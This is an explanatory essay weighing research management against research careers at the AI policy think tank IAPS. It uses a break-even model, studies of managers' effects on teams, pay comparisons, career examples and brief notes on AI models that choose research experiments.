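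Formal programmes for people other than researchers are newer. The Generator Residency, planned for June to August 2026, was to give 15 to 30 people practice at running projects. It aimed to place most of those who wanted jobs within a year of its end, and that year is not yet over. Even a high placement rate would be weak evidence about how scarce research managers are, because the residency was designed for generalists of many kinds.

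IAPS has hired from outside the field more than once. Zoe Williams had managed analytics and product teams in the technology industry before she joined, and Rosen and Yap came from neighbouring areas of policy. Leigh Nolan brought 14 years of national security experience in the US government (IAPS, *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director*), though she was hired for a policy post, not as a research manager. The institute seems able to attract senior people, at least when the job is close to what they already do.

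Outsiders have a harder time where employers expect detailed knowledge of AI safety. 80,000 Hours described experienced professionals who apply for jobs that match their background and receive an early, vague rejection, often because they have not shown that they understand the organisation's priorities. Busy staff are reluctant to teach them. Some employers now run reading groups for new staff, send them to conferences or give them a mentor, but 80,000 Hours gave no figures on whether this works.

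Short contracts let both sides try the arrangement before committing. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that contracting and consulting were underused and low-risk. Its two examples are encouraging but far from research management. One person helped run an event and was later referred to a full-time job, and 80,000 Hours itself hired another who had built a database of job candidates as a side project. Some employers interviewed by MATS Research suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates, but they were discussing researchers, not research managers. A month is long enough to see whether someone can plan a project and comment usefully on a draft, but probably too short to see whether researchers do better work under that person or want to stay.

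## Managing research compared with doing it

When a researcher becomes a manager, the think tank loses some or all of that person's research. The change is worthwhile only if the rest of the team improves enough to more than make up for the loss.

### How much a manager has to add

Suppose each researcher on a team produces one unit of useful work a year. Nobody can measure policy research in units, so the numbers here are illustrative. If someone gives up *r* units of their own research to manage *n* colleagues, the team breaks even when the manager raises the colleagues' output by *r/n*. This proportional rise is the manager's multiplier.

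| Research the manager gives up | Rise needed with three researchers | Rise needed with six researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 17% | 8% |
| 1 unit | 33% | 17% |
| 2 units | 67% | 33% |

The last row is for someone twice as productive as the people they would manage. Even with six direct reports, the most IAPS allows, such a person has to make each of them a third more productive.

A team's output can rise by 17% without anyone working faster. If one researcher in six was about to spend the year on a useless question and the manager moves that person to a useful one, the team gains a year of useful research. That alone makes up for the research the manager no longer does. A manager who moves someone from a useful question to a useless one reduces the team's output by the same amount.

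This simple version compares a managed team with an unmanaged one, but a think tank that loses one candidate usually hires another. The decision should depend on the manager's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if this person takes the job and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Ana could either manage six researchers, who each produce one unit of research, or do research herself. As a manager, she would raise the team's output by 25%, while the next-best manager would raise it by 15%, so choosing her adds 0.6 units. As a researcher, she would produce 1.5 units and the next-best researcher 1.2, so the think tank loses only 0.3 units of research by making her a manager, and she should manage. But if the next-best manager would raise output by 22%, choosing Ana adds only 0.18 units, and she should do research.

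A shortage of managers affects this comparison because it means the next-best candidate is weaker or the post stays empty. Ana will probably never meet the other candidates, so she can't observe any of this directly. The employer has seen them all and can better judge how far ahead of them she is.

The other correction is for researchers who could not have been hired without a manager. Suppose a team of three has money for three more people but nobody to supervise them. A new manager gives up one unit of research and makes everyone 10% more productive. With only the original three, the team loses 0.7 units overall. With the three recruits, who together produce 3.3 units, it gains 2.6, far more than one extra researcher would add.

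Much of that gain may come at the expense of other organisations. If each recruit would have produced 0.7 units elsewhere, the field as a whole gains only 0.5 units, and if they would have done just as well elsewhere, it loses 0.7. At the $174,000 a year that Wildeford estimated for each researcher in 2023, three recruits also cost over half a million dollars a year, which a funder could have spent on something else. The argument for management is therefore strongest when good applicants would otherwise leave the field and a funder has already committed the money.

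### What studies of managers have found

Nobody appears to have measured what managers add at a think tank, but economists have measured what managers add in jobs where output is easy to count. In *The Value of Bosses* (2012), Lazear, Shaw and Stanton used daily records for 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses at a large service company, from June 2006 to May 2010. The workers handled about ten customer transactions an hour, and a computer timed each one. Workers changed bosses three or four times a year, so the economists could compare the same worker's speed under different bosses.

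At that company, replacing a boss at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised the output of a nine-person team by about as much as adding a tenth worker. Replacing a middling boss with one at the 90th percentile added about six transactions an hour, or roughly 60% of a worker's output, which is less than an extra worker would have added. This second comparison is close to Ana's situation, where the alternative is another manager.

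The comparison with having no boss is much less certain, because the company had no teams without one. Lazear and colleagues assumed that a boss at the 10th percentile was as productive as a worker at the 90th. On that assumption, the average boss added 18 transactions an hour to a team that handled about 100, which made a boss about 1.75 times as productive as a worker. The team would then produce about 22% more than without a boss, twice the increase that a boss of nine workers needs to break even. But if a boss at the 10th percentile added nothing, the average boss would add only about six transactions an hour, and the team would do better with another worker. The figure of 1.75 is therefore weak evidence that a manager is worth more than a researcher.

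The same data suggest that a manager's multiplier shrinks as the team grows. Workers gained somewhat less from the same boss on a larger team, and the study estimated that doubling the team raised the boss's total effect by only about 60%. The loss is probably greater in research, where managers spend much of their time on one person's draft or problem. If a manager could help only one researcher at a time, six researchers would gain no more in total than three, and the low break-even figure for a team of six would be misleading.

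Handling customer transactions is also a very different job from policy research. The bosses mostly taught and motivated people. They rarely hired people or assigned tasks, and the workers on a team barely interacted. A research manager at IAPS has a large say in which questions the team studies, and so can help or harm the team's work in more ways than those bosses could. The findings on staff turnover may apply better to think tanks. Workers under a boss who was one standard deviation better than average were 12% less likely to leave at any given time, and losing one specialist on export controls would badly hurt a think tank that has only three.

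*How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) tested managers in a laboratory experiment with 555 participants. It assigned each manager at random to four different teams of three and controlled for how well everyone did the tasks alone. The manager's skill mattered about as much to a team's results as the members' combined ability at the tasks. Good managers noticed bottlenecks, gave people the work that suited them and kept them motivated, all of which a research manager also has to do. But the team members were strangers working on short, scored exercises, and as with the service company, the comparison was between better and worse managers.

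The evidence closest to creative or analytical work comes from computer games. *People and process, suits and innovators* (Mollick, 2012) examined whether differences between companies or between individuals better explain how firms perform. According to Power Magazine, middle managers accounted for about 22% of the variation in revenue between projects, the creative "innovators" for 7% and the company for 21%. So managers can matter a great deal when the work is not routine. But these percentages describe how much results differ, so they cannot show whether a studio would gain more from another manager or another designer.

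### Pay, credit and later jobs

A researcher at IAPS has little financial reason to become a manager. IAPS's *Researchers / Senior Researchers* (2025) offered senior researchers $111,000 to $220,000, the same range as for senior research managers that summer. In September 2026, IAPS's *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher* still offered senior researchers up to $200,000.

Managing research and doing it require many of the same skills. Senior researchers at IAPS lead projects, mentor colleagues, review work outside their own area and help the research manager plan. A manager also learns to hire, raise money, assess performance and choose between other people's projects. A researcher learns one subject much more deeply, which may be why officials call them rather than someone else.

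Researchers also get more of the public credit. People in research roles at IAPS generally own their projects, and senior ones speak at conferences and become known for their expertise. The institute also expects a team leader to be "a public face" for the team, but mostly for work that others have written. A manager may have chosen the question, fixed the method and rewritten the summary of a report published under someone else's name.

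Neither of the institute's advertisements for managers mentions time for the manager's own research. A part-time manager, or one supervising only two or three people, might keep some. A manager with a full team of six may well have none, given the hours supervision can take. Someone who wants to keep publishing should agree on research time before accepting the job.

Researchers can try management on a short contract without giving up research for good. In May 2026 a researcher who had managed six groups on a fellowship recommended that technical AI safety researchers who did not yet have a permanent job spend about three months managing five research groups, instead of joining one as a participant. The manager would see five styles of mentoring and five sets of mistakes, which might take a researcher more than a year to encounter. Each group would have a mentor and three or four participants,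 so the manager would also get to know up to 25 people, some of them at possible future employers.

The same researcher said that contract managers make no progress on their own research, may lose momentum on existing projects and can find managing people emotionally taxing. The researcher added that someone who has not yet been first author of a paper at a leading machine learning conference should probably do that before managing. The researcher made the comparison deliberately one-sided and was considering a permanent move into research management.

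The case for a three-month fellowship management contract is weaker for policy researchers. They rely less on conference papers, so three months of research might instead produce a memo that an official uses, or lead a mentor to hire them. Fellowship managers also rarely decide what a team should study, so a researcher who took the contract would learn only part of an IAPS team leader's job. They would still find out in three months whether they like the work.

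Two careers show where research management can lead. Michael Aird chose research management because he thought effective altruism was short of managers, and he later co-founded IAPS. He then joined the predecessor of the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology in its early months, helped the centre grow to more than 100 people and became an associate director. He now directs the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker, according to MATS's *Michael Aird*. Renan Araujo was a research manager at Rethink Priorities and then at IAPS, where he now runs its fellowship and other projects for developing talent.

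Both men moved further from research and into jobs with influence over who enters the field or what gets funded. Neither career proves that management experience led to those jobs, because Araujo had already co-founded an organisation and served as chief of staff to appeal judges in Brazil, and because managers whose careers stalled are much harder to find. The two careers also don't support the idea that a spell in management speeds up a return to research.

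### Reasons to stay in research

Good researchers may be scarcer than good managers. Clarke's 2023 interviews found very few people who could develop detailed policy proposals, and someone who does this well may be almost impossible to replace. If Ana would produce two units as a researcher and her replacement only one, she has to beat the next-best manager by 17 percentage points to justify leaving research, and few people could be confident of that. The case for management is much stronger for someone whose research is ordinary. One leader of a research organisation, who described their own early research as average or worse, thought that switching to management had done far more good and had probably produced a dozen or more researchers who would not otherwise have been there.

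AI that does research may change which skills are scarce. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts eight problems in AI research and had them choose experiments, which a separate coding agent then ran. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. But the researchers had already chosen the problems, and when they hid the scoring method from two other models on four of them, the models' efficiency roughly halved. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Both studies concern technical research, and policy questions seldom have a score. If policy research develops in the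 same way, choosing questions and judging answers will take up more of the work, which favours people with the judgement of a good manager. Think tanks won't necessarily need more managers, though, because each researcher may direct a group of AI agents, and a think tank may then need fewer researchers. If AI simply doubles everyone's output, including what the manager would have produced, the break-even percentage stays the same.

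Some people think the field has too much research and too little advocacy. One advocate, whose organisation had failed to win money from most of the field's large donors, counted about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates in US AI governance. The count is approximate because it relied on public websites and quick judgements about who belonged in which group. The advocate argued that researchers produce more good ideas than anyone can take to decision-makers, and that support staff are only worth having when the team they support is large. By that reasoning, a research manager supports researchers who support a very small group of advocates.

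If this is right, it counts against doing research as much as managing it, since a 20% increase in something of little value is also worth little. The case for managing may be slightly stronger. The team leader at IAPS is in charge of contact with government agencies, AI companies and other think tanks, and can move researchers towards questions that advocates need answered, which is one of the changes the advocate wanted. But the advocate also thought that part-time advocates are less effective per hour. A good manager who is persuaded by this argument should probably look for a team of advocates to manage.

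Good researchers may make bad managers. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) studied sales staff at 131 firms. The best salespeople were more likely to be promoted, but the teams they then managed tended to sell less. Research skill is probably more useful to a research manager than sales skill is to a sales manager, because reviewing drafts and choosing projects both require it. Even so, a think tank that treats a strong publication record as sufficient for promotion risks promoting some researchers who can't manage.

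Wanting to manage is also a poor guide to who will manage well. Weidmann and colleagues ran an experiment in which half of the teams were managed by whoever wanted the role most, and those teams did slightly worse than teams with a randomly chosen manager. The people keenest to manage tended to overestimate their social skills. The best predictor of a good manager was skill at deciding where to direct limited attention. A think tank could test this by asking candidates to choose between several plausible projects and explain what they would drop.

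In its review of research management, 80,000 Hours recommends the career only sometimes, depending on personal fit, and bases this on what it calls a shallow investigation. The service company's records support the emphasis on fit, since differences between bosses changed a team's hourly output more than three times as much as differences between individual workers did. A particular researcher would therefore learn little about whether to switch from an average multiplier, even an accurate one. They would learn more by supervising two or three fellows for a few months, especially if the fellows can say anonymously whether the supervision helped.
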